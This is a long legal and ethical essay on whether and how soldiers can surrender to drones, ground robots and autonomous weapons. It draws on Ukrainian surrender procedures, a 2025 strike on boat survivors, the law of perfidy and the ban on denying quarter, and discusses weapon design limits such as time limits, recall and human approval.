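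In one of their training exercises, a platoon has taken 60 prisoners and has no room for them in its trenches, so four guards take them to a building 500 metres away. Fighting breaks out and the commander calls the guards back. The suggested answer is that the guards should return and leave the prisoners in the building unharmed, even though the prisoners may well rejoin their own army.

A defender of the strict view could reply that this rewards people for waiting. Soldiers under an aircraft could raise their hands, keep them up until it runs low on fuel, and then return to their gun. They would lose their protection as soon as they touched the gun, but by then the aircraft would be gone. This is a real drawback, but states accepted much the same one in the protocol, which requires captors to release prisoners they can't evacuate. A strict reader can still object that this duty covers only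 people already in the captor's power, and that whether the soldiers under the aircraft are in its power is the point in dispute.

Jasutis and colleagues have the better argument on the wording of Article 41. But the United States never joined the protocol, so an American crew will follow the manual.

Separating the duty to stop firing from the duty to look after a prisoner resolves part of the disagreement. Article 41 requires an attacker to stop when the signal is clear. The duties to shelter, feed and treat a prisoner come from the Third Geneva Convention and begin when he has "fallen into the power of the enemy". A machine that can't take prisoners can still fulfil the duty to stop firing.

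### The "I Want to Live" procedure

Ukraine has organised its drone surrenders so that somebody is always waiting to take custody. In September 2022, its headquarters for the treatment of prisoners of war launched a project called "I Want to Live", which lets Russian soldiers arrange their surrender in advance. Pieced together from the accounts of Jasutis and colleagues, Wallace and Reeves, and Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte, it works like this:

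1. **Contact.** The soldier calls a hotline or writes through a website or messaging app. Staff at a secret site record his details and pass them to the military units concerned. They give priority to senior officers, who may have useful intelligence.
2. **Rendezvous.** The staff give him coordinates and a time. He has to be punctual because the drone can't stay in the air for long.
3. **Raised hands.** When the drone arrives, he keeps it in sight, puts down his weapon and raises both hands.
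4. **Acknowledgement.** The operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has understood. Some drones reportedly use a loudspeaker.
5. **Escort.** The drone flies slowly towards Ukrainian lines and the soldier follows. If he loses it, he stops and waits for another.
6. **Handover.** Ukrainian soldiers meet him and take him prisoner.

Wallace and Reeves point out that a soldier who calls the surrender hotline and then goes back to his unit to wait for a good moment is still a lawful target, even for the army he has promised to surrender to. They think he becomes *hors de combat* when he meets the drone, puts down his weapon and starts to follow it. Until then, he has to get away from his own unit and cross ground where any Ukrainian crew that hasn't heard about him may lawfully attack him.

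The number of people who have used the procedure is unclear. Ukraine's defence ministry had counted 1.2 million inquiries by February 2023, while the project's spokesman had reported, at the start of January, just over 4,000 requests to surrender. Many of the inquiries presumably came from people who were only curious. Some callers also had no plan to surrender yet but wanted to know how to do it if things got worse. By February, the ministry had confirmed only one surrender to a drone, with a video from November 2022.

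Russia blocked the hotline's numbers and threatened to punish soldiers who called. It also copied part of the idea. According to the Russian news agency TASS, which Jasutis and colleagues cite, Russian drone operators send text messages urging Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms.

### Can a drone operator control a prisoner?

If custody matters, it has to be defined. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte argue that a Ukrainian drone operator already has enough control over the surrendering soldier at the rendezvous for the surrender to be complete, well before the soldier reaches a trench.

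They compare the operator to a single infantryman sent out to bring back a group of Russians. Few people would doubt that the Russians had surrendered once they started following the infantryman's directions. The operator can do much the same from a distance. He can check that a surrendering soldier is standing still with his hands up, signal that he has understood, and lead the soldier to a collection point. The law doesn't say how close a captor has to be.

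The drone doesn't have to be armed, either. If twenty Russians can surrender to an enemy medic, who may be unarmed, Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte see no reason they couldn't surrender to the operator of an unarmed drone. An unarmed drone can't stop anyone from running away, but they treat escape as a separate legal issue. The lack of a weapon matters only in judging whether the surrender is genuine, since someone who surrenders to something harmless may be pretending.

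This argument is persuasive for the arrangement described, in which both sides have agreed on a place and troops are waiting nearby. It is less persuasive when an attack drone with a few minutes of battery left finds a soldier in a wood and no troops are within reach. A medic can also search someone for grenades and bandage a wound, which a camera can't do. The argument depends on the operator, so it doesn't support treating an autonomous weapon that nobody is watching as a captor.

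If Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte are wrong and the surrender isn't complete until soldiers physically take the man into custody, he could still be a lawful target during the walk under the American manual. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte doubt this would matter much in practice, because Ukraine has good reason to protect people who are following its instructions.

If they are right, the consequences are more demanding. Ukraine would owe the man the full protection of the Third Geneva Convention while the only Ukrainian thing near him was a quadcopter. They raise several questions about this and leave them open:

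- If he can't move for a long time, does Ukraine have to drop him food and shelter?
- If he is wounded, does it have to send medics to him?
- If he has to take a roundabout route, how does the operator tell other Ukrainian units not to shoot him?
- Who protects him in a chemical or radiological attack?

The question about other units is probably the most urgent. If the man takes an hour to walk 3 kilometres and each drone can stay with him for 20 minutes, he needs at least three drones in turn. The operators could lose him at each change, and any unit that hasn't been told of his surrender would see a Russian soldier walking towards Ukrainian lines. The operator can't mark him as a prisoner in a way that another crew would recognise.

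Shelter and medicine are easier to deal with, at least in law, because the captor has to provide them only as far as it can. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte note that negligently failing to do so isn't a grave breach, the convention's term for its most serious violations. But if taking control of someone brings duties that are hard to fulfil, a commander may wrongly conclude that it's better to use weapons that never take control of anyone.

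### Surrenders to ground robots

Since 2025, Ukraine has also reported surrenders to armed ground robots, and nearly everything known about these surrenders comes from the Ukrainian military or its suppliers.

The earliest well-known case was in the Kharkiv region in or shortly before July 2025. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* relays the account of the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, which announced the surrender on 9 July with a video dated 8 July. Neither gives the date of the fighting. The brigade had failed to take a Russian position in a tree line, so it sent a flying attack drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines, with more than 20 kilograms of explosive in all. They blew in the entrance to a dugout. As another robot approached, the two surviving soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender.

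The robot was full of mines, so its operators could accept a surrender only by not detonating it. A small reconnaissance drone then came down and led the men to a spot where they lay on the ground, and infantry moved in to secure the position. People controlled both the robot and the drone. The brigade's claim that nobody fired a shot is true only if blowing up a dugout is not counted as firing.

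In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that unmanned systems had for the first time taken a position on their own and that its defenders had surrendered. He didn't say where or when. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggested an assault north of Kharkiv in December 2025, but the *Wall Street Journal* had reported no surrender there, and the Ukrainians who entered the position found corpses. Defense One traced the claim to the brigade's July 2025 post. This is very likely right, because Zelensky repeated almost word for word the post's statement that the operation took place "without infantry and without losses on our side". His announcement therefore wasn't evidence of a new surrender.

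In late January 2026, the Droid TW-7.62, a robot with a machine gun, captured three soldiers. *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* (Khomenko, 2026) places the capture in the direction of Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, where the same brigade was operating the robot. The footage shows the men walking up to the robot one at a time, taking off their gear and lying down beside it. It records orders and obedience better than most drone videos, but it comes from the robot's manufacturer, which gains from showing that its product works. Euromaidan Press called the robot autonomous but also reports that it operates under remote supervision, and there is no evidence that the robot decided to accept the surrender.

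In March 2026, a Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Mengel described a surrender near Huliaipole, in the south-east, by men who didn't know they faced a robot. They heard a machine gun close by and gave up. Ukrainian troops were right behind the robot, so this surrender would count even under the strict view. The law doesn't require soldiers to know who or what is shooting at them. But soldiers who think they are surrendering to infantry will signal to infantry, for example by shouting, and these men were lucky that some infantry was there.

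All the machines in these cases appear to have been remotely operated. Defense One quotes the analyst John Hardie, who said in February 2026 that ground robots need an operator's constant attention because they can't yet navigate reliably by themselves. Their operators also have to stay in touch with the crews of the drones overhead, who can see much more.

Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has given the only overall figure. Khomenko reports him as saying that more than 100 Russian soldiers laid down their weapons that winter thanks to unmanned units. The number is plausible, but Fedorov didn't explain how his ministry counted or how much the drones contributed in each case. A drone can be only part of the cause. In one surrender in north-eastern Ukraine, a drone broadcast a warning to a group of Russians, two of them gave up, and those two persuaded three others to join them.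 According to the Ukrainian brigade, Russian commanders fired at one of their own men as he tried to surrender.

Fedorov added that each prisoner is a chance to bring a captured Ukrainian home. Mengel said his unit can't refuse a surrender because it needs prisoners to exchange. Crews therefore have a practical reason to spare men they see only on a screen.

There is also no matching figure for failed surrenders, so a hundred successful ones could be most of the attempts or a small part of them. Ukraine publishes these videos partly to persuade other Russians to surrender, and a video of a drone killing a man with his hands up would have the opposite effect. Such killings tend to come to light in other ways. The public learned about the Apache crew from a leak, and US senators learned from the press about a 2025 attack on two men who may have been trying to surrender.

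### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025, in the Caribbean, American forces fired a missile at a speedboat they suspected of carrying drugs, killing nine of the eleven people on board. The other two climbed onto the overturned hull and waved their arms while an American aircraft filmed them. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, ordered another attack after about 45 minutes. Three more missiles killed the two men and sank the wreck. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*, a legal analysis, puts the interval at 41 minutes and describes the attacking aircraft as a drone.

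Bradley was much better placed to recognise a surrender than an infantryman in a trench, because he was in no danger, had most of an hour, and had a lawyer in the room.

People who saw the video or heard Bradley's briefings disagreed about the waving. Five of them told The Intercept that the men must have been signalling to the aircraft, for help, for rescue or to surrender. But a US official familiar with Bradley's thinking said Bradley hadn't seen it as a "two-arm surrender". A member of Congress who watched the video thought at least one man had used both arms. Four former military lawyers rejected the defence, and two of them called it ridiculous. Bradley told members of Congress that his legal adviser had found the second attack lawful, but the advice isn't public.

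Public accounts of what the men were doing also changed. Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear*, by the lawyers Michael Schmitt, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman, lists three versions. In the earliest reports, the men were clinging to wreckage. In later accounts, they had been on board and in contact with other smugglers' boats. After seeing the video, some members of Congress described two shirtless, unarmed men on a piece of capsized hull, with no radio.

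It is unclear whether the men were surrendering. Waving is an ordinary way to ask for help, but someone holding on to a hull may not have both arms free to raise. Just Security adds that the men may not have known they had been attacked, and could have blamed an engine failure or a stray explosive. If so, they weren't surrendering, because they didn't know there was anyone to surrender to.

But the law protects shipwrecked people whether or not they signal surrender. Under the 1977 protocol, the shipwrecked include anyone, soldier or civilian, in peril at sea through misfortune, including when an enemy sinks their boat. They lose protection only if they commit a hostile act or try to escape, and two men on a disabled hull could do neither. The American manual sets a similar test and calls attacking such people "dishonorable and inhumane".

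The official commentary on the Second Geneva Convention, which covers war at sea, is particularly strict about small boats. Attackers have so few people to watch that they can notice when someone stops fighting, so they are obliged to. That reasoning would apply even more strongly to a crew with a camera and 41 minutes to watch.

The Pentagon has also defended the attack in a way that doesn't depend on how the men waved. Bradley reportedly said he was aiming at the wreck, which was still afloat with cocaine aboard. The men's deaths would then be incidental to an attack on an object. Just Security answers that drugs aren't a military target, and that even if they were, the attackers could have rescued the men, or dropped them a raft and let them get clear. Bradley also noted that the men might have drifted to safety and gone back to trafficking, but almost any shipwrecked sailor might survive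 and resume what he was doing. After the Second World War, a German submarine commander made a related argument, that survivors of the *Peleus* might have been able to signal, and the court rejected it.

All of this assumes that the laws of war applied. President Trump has said that the United States is in an armed conflict with Latin American drug cartels, and a classified Justice Department opinion supports him. Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman think this is plainly wrong. An armed conflict with a group that isn't a state requires an organised armed group and fighting of some intensity, and here only the United States had used military force. Most of the cartels are organised for crime, not military operations.

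Without an armed conflict, human rights law governs the strikes. It allows a state to kill someone intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. The missile that killed the first nine people would then be as unlawful as the ones that killed the survivors. Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman conclude that there were no war crimes, because there was no armed conflict, but that the killings may amount to murder under domestic law. Surrender has no special role in this analysis, because a suspect in peacetime doesn't have to surrender to be protected from a missile.

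More than a year later, the main evidence is still not public. Members of Congress were demanding the unedited video in June 2026, according to *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (Toropin, 2026). The watchdog group American Oversight has sued for records of the order. In August, the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians worldwide in 2025, but its count excluded everyone killed on the boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). By the anniversary of the first strike, the campaign had killed 227 people, and POGO complained in *One Year and 227 Deaths Later, the Public Still Doesn’t Have Answers* (2026) that the administration had still not explained itself.

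American forces seem to have stopped attacking survivors after September 2025. One government official took this as proof that they knew the earlier attack was wrong, but it could also reflect a change of policy. Being spared a second attack has often not been enough to save the survivors. After a strike on 16 October 2025, the Americans picked up two men and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. On 27 October they saw a man clinging to wreckage and alerted the Mexican navy, which didn't find him. A strike on 16 June 2026 left two survivors, and the US Coast Guard gave up looking for them after a day. When another strike that week left six people in the water, the military again notified the Coast Guard, but Toropin could not establish whether anyone had rescued them.

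## False surrender and surrender used as a tactic

Holding fire when an enemy raises his hands is risky because he may be lying. The law makes some false surrenders a crime to reduce that risk. But the crime covers harm to people, so it offers little protection to machines.

### What counts as perfidy

Article 37 of the 1977 protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, and gives feigned surrender as an example. International Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a reference page for lawyers, breaks the offence into four conditions:

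1. The deception concerns a protection that the laws of war specifically provide.
2. It invites the enemy to believe that he has this protection or must grant it.
3. The deceiver intends to betray that trust.
4. Someone dies or suffers injury as a result.

The ICRC holds that capturing someone this way also breaks customary law, while the United States holds that it may not.

Because of the fourth condition, deceit that destroys only property is not prohibited perfidy. A soldier who raises his hands, lets a robot approach and then blows it up has apparently not broken Article 37 if nobody is hurt. If he waved a white flag, he might still have broken a separate ban on misusing the flag of truce. *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army course text, notes that the ICRC could not win support for an absolute ban on perfidy at the conference that drafted the protocol. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between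 Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses*, a law article, argues that the current law therefore fails in its purpose of stopping people from eroding legal protections by abusing them.

Lawful ruses mislead the enemy about the facts without making a false claim to legal protection. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes a fake radio call he made from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025. He knew the Russians were listening, so he called for help, pretending to be in a trench they might already have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, along with an unarmed man who was apparently their prisoner. The Ukrainians then knew who held the trench. Falsely announcing a surrender and then shooting whoever came to accept it would have been perfidy.

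Maurin, who now runs a company that makes decoys, thinks armies should also try to deceive the software that detects and classifies targets. He admits this is a proposal he has not seen work. A fake surrender signal would be one way to deceive that software, and probably one of the cheapest.

A misread signal can't be perfidy because it involves no deceit. A sincere change of mind can't be perfidy either. Someone who honestly surrenders and later grabs a rifle loses his protection, but he did not intend to betray anyone when he raised his hands. *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) lists other acts that can end protection, including trying to contact one's own side and destroying equipment.

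People also change their minds the other way, fighting until the last moment and then giving up. In a video that Kyiv Post could not verify, a Russian soldier throws bits of a wrecked armoured vehicle at a Ukrainian drone before raising his hands and walking to the Ukrainian lines. His surrender was late, but nothing suggests it was false. Soldiers who have just been under fire often don't distinguish between late and false surrenders. In July 1943, Captain John Compton had 36 prisoners shot near Biscari airfield in Sicily. At his court martial, as HistoryNet recounts, he testified that General Patton had told officers to kill any enemy who kept shooting until the Americans were within 200 yards and then wanted to surrender. Patton said people had misconstrued his remarks, and the court acquitted Compton.

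### Three disputed cases and what followed

Sometimes only part of a unit surrenders. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender, and Argentine fire killed all three. Accounts of the incident differ. An American legal handbook that Buchan quotes suggests that one group of Argentines was surrendering and another was not. The shooting was arguably treachery if the men with the flag fired, but not if the shots came from others who hadn't seen the flag.

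The British continued to take prisoners, and about a thousand Argentines surrendered at Goose Green the next day. The lesson, according to the handbook, is that whoever raises a white flag has to come forward himself. During the same war, the head of the British army's legal service advised that troops still under fire could stay where they were and tell surrendering men to come to them, provided this did not send the men into crossfire.

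In November 2022, at Makiivka in eastern Ukraine, ten Russian soldiers came out of a shed and lay face down in a farmyard in front of Ukrainian soldiers. An eleventh then came out and opened fire. The Ukrainians shot him, and later drone footage showed most of the others dead where they had been lying. The Moscow Times' *Visual Investigation Details Captive Russian Troops’ Deaths By Shooting* (2022) reports that experts disagreed about whether the Ukrainians had committed a war crime or acted in self-defence. The war crimes researcher Iva Vukusic thought it depended on whether they shot the ten men in the heat of the moment or in revenge. She added that all the Russians might well have survived if the eleventh had not fired.

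Each government told the story in its own favour. Russia's parliament condemned the killing of unarmed prisoners but did not mention the man who opened fire, as the American broadcaster VOA pointed out. Ukrainian prosecutors began a perfidy investigation, according to Ukrinform's *Perfidy inquiry launched over incident with Russian military “surrendering” to Ukrainian troops* (2022). Militarnyi's *In Makiyivka, the Russians pretended to surrender and opened fire*, a Ukrainian account, says that the shooting seriously injured one Ukrainian and that none of the surrendering men had warned about their armed companion. They may have stayed silent because they were part of a plot, because they were too frightened to speak, or because they did not know what he would do. If they had surrendered sincerely, they were still protected despite his attack.

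Ukraine kept taking prisoners after the shooting at Makiivka. *How to Surrender to a Drone* (Schneier, 2022) describes a video of instructions for Russian soldiers that the Ukrainian army released a month later. The shooting can't have prompted the surrender project, because Ukraine had already opened its surrender hotline. But the drone procedure does reduce the danger exposed at Makiivka, since the surrendering soldier leaves his companions behind before he meets any Ukrainian soldiers.

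False surrenders had a much greater effect in the Pacific during the Second World War, where they helped persuade many American units to stop asking for surrenders. Japan's treatment of prisoners also contributed, so it's hard to say how much the tricks mattered on their own. American troops came to expect a trick whenever a Japanese soldier raised his hands, whereas the British and the Ukrainians seem to have treated the false surrenders they faced as exceptions.

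### Spoofing a machine

Spoofing a machine means feeding it a false signal that it treats as real. Sparrow points out that if an autonomous weapon spares everyone who appears to surrender, enemy troops can raise their hands whenever it threatens them and resume fighting once it leaves.

A machine might detect a false surrender if the troops opened fire as soon as it broke off its attack. It would be harder to judge what to do if the same troops raised their hands again. To attack them lawfully, the machine would have to determine with great confidence that both surrenders were false. Troops who have faked one surrender may later surrender sincerely, perhaps because they have run out of ammunition.

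Punishment is also unlikely unless the weapon records what happens and sends the footage to people who can act on it. If jamming cuts the link and the troops then destroy the weapon, they destroy the evidence too. Sparrow calls such tricks illegal, but Article 37 may not prohibit them unless they lead to someone's death, injury or capture.

Troops can sometimes be spared without faking surrender. If designers programmed a weapon to attack only people who were firing, troops could stop shooting until it left. Sparrow considers this entirely ethical, because the troops would not be claiming any protection. The attacker also gains from both this pause and a fake surrender, since the troops aren't shooting at anyone while the weapon is overhead.

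A harder problem arises when soldiers genuinely surrender but no crewed unit nearby can take them prisoner. Sparrow argues in a note that they then have the right to take up arms again after a reasonable time, though he doesn't say how long that is. Doing so would make them lawful targets again, but it would break no rule.

Suppose two men raise their hands to a drone, which circles for 20 minutes and leaves. Within two hours, both are back at their machine gun. One meant to surrender but gave up waiting, while the other never meant to. The two men would look the same in the drone's recording. Sparrow fears that armies aware of this may come to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be disastrous.

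Ukraine's instruction to wait for another drone if the first one leaves helps distinguish real surrenders from false ones. A soldier who is still waiting unarmed when the second drone arrives is probably sincere. His absence wouldn't prove that the surrender was false, since he may have been shelled or his own officers may have found him.

Faking a surrender is also dangerous if a soldier's own side shoots at men who give up. In a video that a Ukrainian battalion published in January 2026, four Russians leave a dugout on orders from a drone's loudspeaker, and a Russian drone attacks them. Two of the four survived, according to *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* (2026), from the Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform. UNITED24 Media's *A Real Hero Is a Dead Hero* reports a similar attack near Chasiv Yar on two men walking behind a drone with their hands up. Few soldiers would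 take such a risk just to fool a drone, so the danger makes their surrender more believable. This doesn't apply if their commander ordered the trick, because he will tell his drone crews not to fire, or if a soldier raises his hands in a wood where only the enemy's machine can see him.

### When honouring a surrender pays

A captor who can't tell real surrenders from false ones can still ask whether accepting them is worthwhile on average. Let B be what he gains by accepting a genuine surrender instead of attacking, and L what he loses by accepting a false one. If a share q of all signals is false, his average gain from accepting is (1 − q)B − qL. This is positive as long as

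q < B / (B + L).

Suppose an infantry squad would lose nine times as much from a false surrender as it gains from a real one, so L = 9B. The squad then breaks even when 10 per cent of surrender signals are false. Out of 100 signals, it gains 90B from the 90 genuine ones and loses 90B from the ten false ones. If a false surrender destroys only a replaceable machine and L = B, the limit rises to 50 per cent. A force that risks only machines can therefore accept surrenders that would be too dangerous for infantry.

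This supports sending a machine first when a surrender looks doubtful. It also suggests that one incident like Makiivka need not stop soldiers from taking prisoners, because one false surrender among hundreds is well below 10 per cent. But soldiers don't know the true share of surrenders that are false, and may greatly overestimate it after hearing about a friend's death.

The squad and its army may also disagree about B. If the army also counts the benefit to its other units and puts the total at 3B, its limit is 3/12, or 25 per cent. When 15 per cent of surrender signals are false, the army wants the squad to accept surrenders, but the squad would rather shoot.

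The law still forbids a captor from shooting a man with his hands up just because 11 per cent of such men have been lying. The captor needs a reasonable basis for thinking that this particular man is lying. The formula predicts when soldiers will be tempted to break this rule, but it counts the value of the prisoner's life only where that life is useful to the captor.

The 50 per cent limit for machines depends on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that a false surrender endangers only the machine. If the machine is worth B, but one false surrender in five also lets an armed man reach the soldiers behind it, causing a further loss of 40B, the average loss is B + 0.2 × 40B = 9B. The limit then falls back to 10 per cent. It can also fall if the man leaves the machine alone but returns to his gun and kills someone the next day.

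The other assumption is that the share of false signals stays the same when captors become more lenient. If raising one's hands always makes a drone go away, soldiers who have no intention of surrendering will start doing it. If 90 per cent of signals were false, accepting them would be worthwhile only if L were less than a ninth of B. Captors can tolerate a larger share of false signals when their machines are cheap, but using cheap machines may also lead to more false signals.

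A captor can limit the danger to people by deciding first whether to hold fire and then whether to send anyone forward. Suppose 30 of 100 surrender signals are false. That is below the machine's limit of 50 per cent, so it holds fire and tells everyone to take off their gear and walk into the open. If 65 of the 70 sincere men obey and only 5 of the 30 pretenders do, about 7 per cent of those who obeyed (5 of 70) are pretending, and soldiers can go forward to collect the group. The five sincere men who didn't obey may be wounded, deaf or unable to understand the language, so the machine can't treat everyone who stays behind as a liar.

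### Genuine surrender on a huge scale

A captor can also suffer when every surrender is sincere. In *Surrender as a Weapon* (Lieber Institute, August 2026), Major Brian Jones, who teaches at the US Army's school for military lawyers, describes how an enemy might exploit this. In his scenario, a state with a larger army orders tens of thousands of its most expendable troops to surrender in the opening hours of a war with the United States. They approach scattered American units with their hands up, intending to become prisoners.

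If an enemy sends large numbers of soldiers to surrender, the Americans may not shoot them or turn them away, and have to guard, feed, treat and evacuate them with troops and trucks needed for the battle. The rules on perfidy don't apply because the soldiers really are surrendering. As Jones puts it, "The weapon is not deceit; it is volume." The enemy has made B negative in the formula. Each additional prisoner is more of a burden to the captor than a benefit, so the captor loses by accepting surrenders even if none are false.

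Jones bases this on real cases in which surrenders overwhelmed the captors. In 1945, so many Germans surrendered that the United States put some of them in a new category, "Disarmed Enemy Forces", partly to avoid the full obligations it owed to prisoners of war. In 1991, perhaps 70,000 or more Iraqi soldiers surrendered, and coalition combat units had to improvise ways to hold them. Jones wants the law to stay as strong as it is, and he wants armies to plan and rehearse for mass surrender, give commanders advance guidance on whom to help first, and arrange to share the burden with allies and the Red Cross.

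The overload is well documented, but Jones gives no example of a state causing it on purpose. The soldiers in his cases were already losing. A government that tried it would lose thousands of troops, whom the enemy could interrogate and exchange. It would also have to trust the enemy to spare them and trust its other soldiers not to surrender too, although surrender tends to spread.

The captor may also have more choices than Jones allows. If Buchan is right that the rule on surrender includes no duty to detain anyone, a unit could destroy the surrendering soldiers' weapons and move on. Releasing tens of thousands of soldiers would spare the captor from having to supply them, but the enemy could rearm them within days, and the captor might have to fight them again.

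Robots could help carry supplies for prisoners. A battalion commander in Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that ground robots handled about 80 per cent of the corps' frontline logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). The same corps captured more than 250 Russians in one operation. Its chief of staff said in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) that the encircled men had lacked adequate food and water, so they presumably needed care at once. Jones's scenario is far larger. If 10,000 prisoners each need five litres of water a day, the water alone weighs 50 tonnes and would take 200 trips a day by robots carrying 250 kilograms each.

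Guarding prisoners would be harder for an automated force, because it has fewer people to spare. Suppose 10,000 prisoners need 500 guards. A brigade of 4,000 soldiers would have to use an eighth of its people, while an automated brigade with the same firepower but only 800 people would have to use more than three-fifths. Even if cameras and drones halved the number of guards needed, nearly a third of the automated brigade's people would be watching prisoners. Others would have to treat the wounded and search for infiltrators. If only 1 per cent of the prisoners were faking surrender, the brigade would have 100 hostile soldiers among them.

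An automated force could keep its combat machines moving and leave a few drones to watch the prisoners. That would protect its advance better than a conventional army could, but the prisoners would remain in the battle area without care. Worse, a force with hardly any people might be tempted to use the American manual's feasibility condition to claim that taking custody is never feasible, and so treat all 10,000 as lawful targets.

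## Rules and designs that keep surrender possible

Soldiers may lawfully ambush, snipe at, shell or bomb an enemy without warning or a chance to surrender. But the 1977 protocol forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An army that covers a valley with weapons unable to recognise surrender might be fighting that way even if none of its officers wanted to. Lawyers have not settled how much the protocol's ban on denying quarter requires, so it is unclear whether that army would be breaking the law.

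### Two readings of the ban on denying quarter

On the narrow reading, the ban on denying quarter covers only people who order, threaten or intend that nobody survive. It would not cover a commander who launches a weapon that can't recognise raised hands but who sincerely wishes it could. The main support for this reading is ordinary military practice. Sparrow cites the military ethicist Stephen Coleman, who notes that combatants usually have no duty to give the enemy an explicit chance to surrender before attacking. Such a duty would make most artillery fire illegal. Even without a duty to invite surrender, however, an army could have a duty not to make it impossible.

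On the wide reading, armies must leave the enemy a real opportunity to surrender. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026), a position paper, leans towards this reading and warns that using autonomous weapons against people may break the ban if the weapons can't recognise a clear surrender, or can't tell that someone is unconscious or wounded. The risk is greatest when an army uses them in swarms or otherwise at scale, because repeated strikes on people already out of the fight could leave no survivors. The paper quotes the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu, who is less cautious and thinks that deploying weapons that can't identify and spare these people would go against the ban. Evangelidi (2018), in *UAV warfare and the law of armed conflict*, argues that even drones with human pilots challenge the ban, because the law assumes a confrontation in which the enemy can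 respond.

Both sides can point to the wording of Article 40. It lists fighting on a no-survivors basis separately from ordering or threatening it, which suggests that the ban covers more than what commanders say. Defenders of the narrow reading can answer that "basis" implies a plan, not a shortcoming in the equipment.

The ICRC's emphasis on scale seems the most sensible approach. Firing one missile that can't recognise surrender is no more a denial of quarter than firing an artillery shell. But if a thousand such weapons patrol a sector for days, with no troops nearby to accept a surrender, the defenders can't save themselves by giving up, and the commander knows this at launch. Sparrow doesn't choose between the readings, but describes the fault in such a case as using a means of warfare that fails to safeguard the opportunity to surrender.

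Under the narrow reading, an army still has other duties. In *Targeting people*, a policy note for the British organisation Article 36, Brehm (2019) points out that attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not protected.

### The torpedo and the hunter

How much a weapon needs to recognise depends partly on how long it operates alone. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from weapons on a "long leash".

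The crew firing a homing torpedo can check beforehand that the target hasn't surrendered, and the torpedo usually hits soon after launch. But an American Mark 48 torpedo fired at maximum range may run for forty minutes, so a ship could surrender after the launch and still be sunk. Sparrow would call that a tragedy but not a war crime, and he doesn't think the torpedo itself needs to recognise surrender.

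His example of a long leash is an uncrewed submarine that hunts all military shipping across a wide area and might strike months after launch. Nobody has looked at the ship it attacks, and the officer who sent the submarine has little idea whether that ship has surrendered.

One reply is that the officer is responsible in both cases and may accept a small enough risk of hitting a ship that has surrendered. Sparrow worries that soldiers may owe the duty of precaution to the particular people they are about to attack, in which case a favourable average calculated before launch is not enough. He adds that the hunter may also break the ban on denying quarter, if the wide reading of that ban is right. Many naval mines are lawful although they can't recognise surrender, but this doesn't settle the question for him, and he remains undecided.

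He adds that if launching a weapon counts as attacking everything it might strike, each ship added to its target list raises the chance of attacking one that has surrendered, however good the weapon's detector is. The ICRC similarly treats each strike as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, so the user must be sure at that moment that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

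The risk of striking someone who has surrendered grows with the time since launch, but it levels off when troops collect prisoners, as they normally do. Suppose that nobody in an area has surrendered when the weapon is launched, that 1 per cent of those still fighting surrender each hour, and that troops collect each of them four hours later. If the weapon strikes one of the enemy soldiers in the area at random after forty minutes, the chance that he has surrendered is about 0.7 per cent. The chance rises to about 4 per cent after four hours and remains there. If nobody collects the prisoners, it reaches 21 per cent after a day. A short time limit between launch and strike therefore matters most for an automated force with few troops to collect prisoners.

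### Time limits, recall and human approval

The simplest way to keep tighter control of an autonomous weapon is to limit how long it stays active, how far it goes and how many attacks it makes. States have set such limits before. A 1907 Hague convention prohibits free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour. But a short time limit makes autonomous weapons less useful, because much of their military appeal lies in waiting for targets that nobody had found at launch.

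A recall signal lets the user give a weapon more freedom and still call off its attack. The ICRC notes that operators can already cancel or suspend attacks by the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles, and by similar systems that protect vehicles. But a recall works only if somebody is watching and the radio link holds, and an enemy who breaks into the link could send the recall. A self-destruct timer needs no link and also disarms a weapon whose owners have since made peace, but it doesn't protect someone who surrenders before the time runs out.

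If a human had to approve each attack, the weapon wouldn't need to recognise surrender at all. But as Sparrow points out, this would give up two of the main advantages of autonomous weapons, their ability to fight when communications fail and to react faster than people. A weapon that needs approval for every attack is no longer autonomous by the usual definition. An army whose enemy jams its radios would probably lose more military capability from this remedy than from any other.

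Human approval also does not guarantee that people who surrender will be spared. The Apache crew in Iraq recognised a surrender, asked for advice and then killed the men. Human control helps only if the person in charge has time to look, a clear enough view, and orders that allow them to spare the people they see.

### Restricting targets and settings

Another group of remedies limits what the weapon may attack. John Canning, an early American advocate of this approach, suggested several versions, and Sparrow found a problem with each.

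- **Only uncrewed machines.** Nobody has a duty to spare a robot that surrenders. However, a robotic tank may look just like a crewed one, and some vehicles can operate either way.
- **Only the enemy's weapons.** Canning imagined machines that would cut up rifles with diamond-tipped saws. In practice, a shot that disables a ship's gun may also hole the ship, and hitting an artillery piece may kill its crew.
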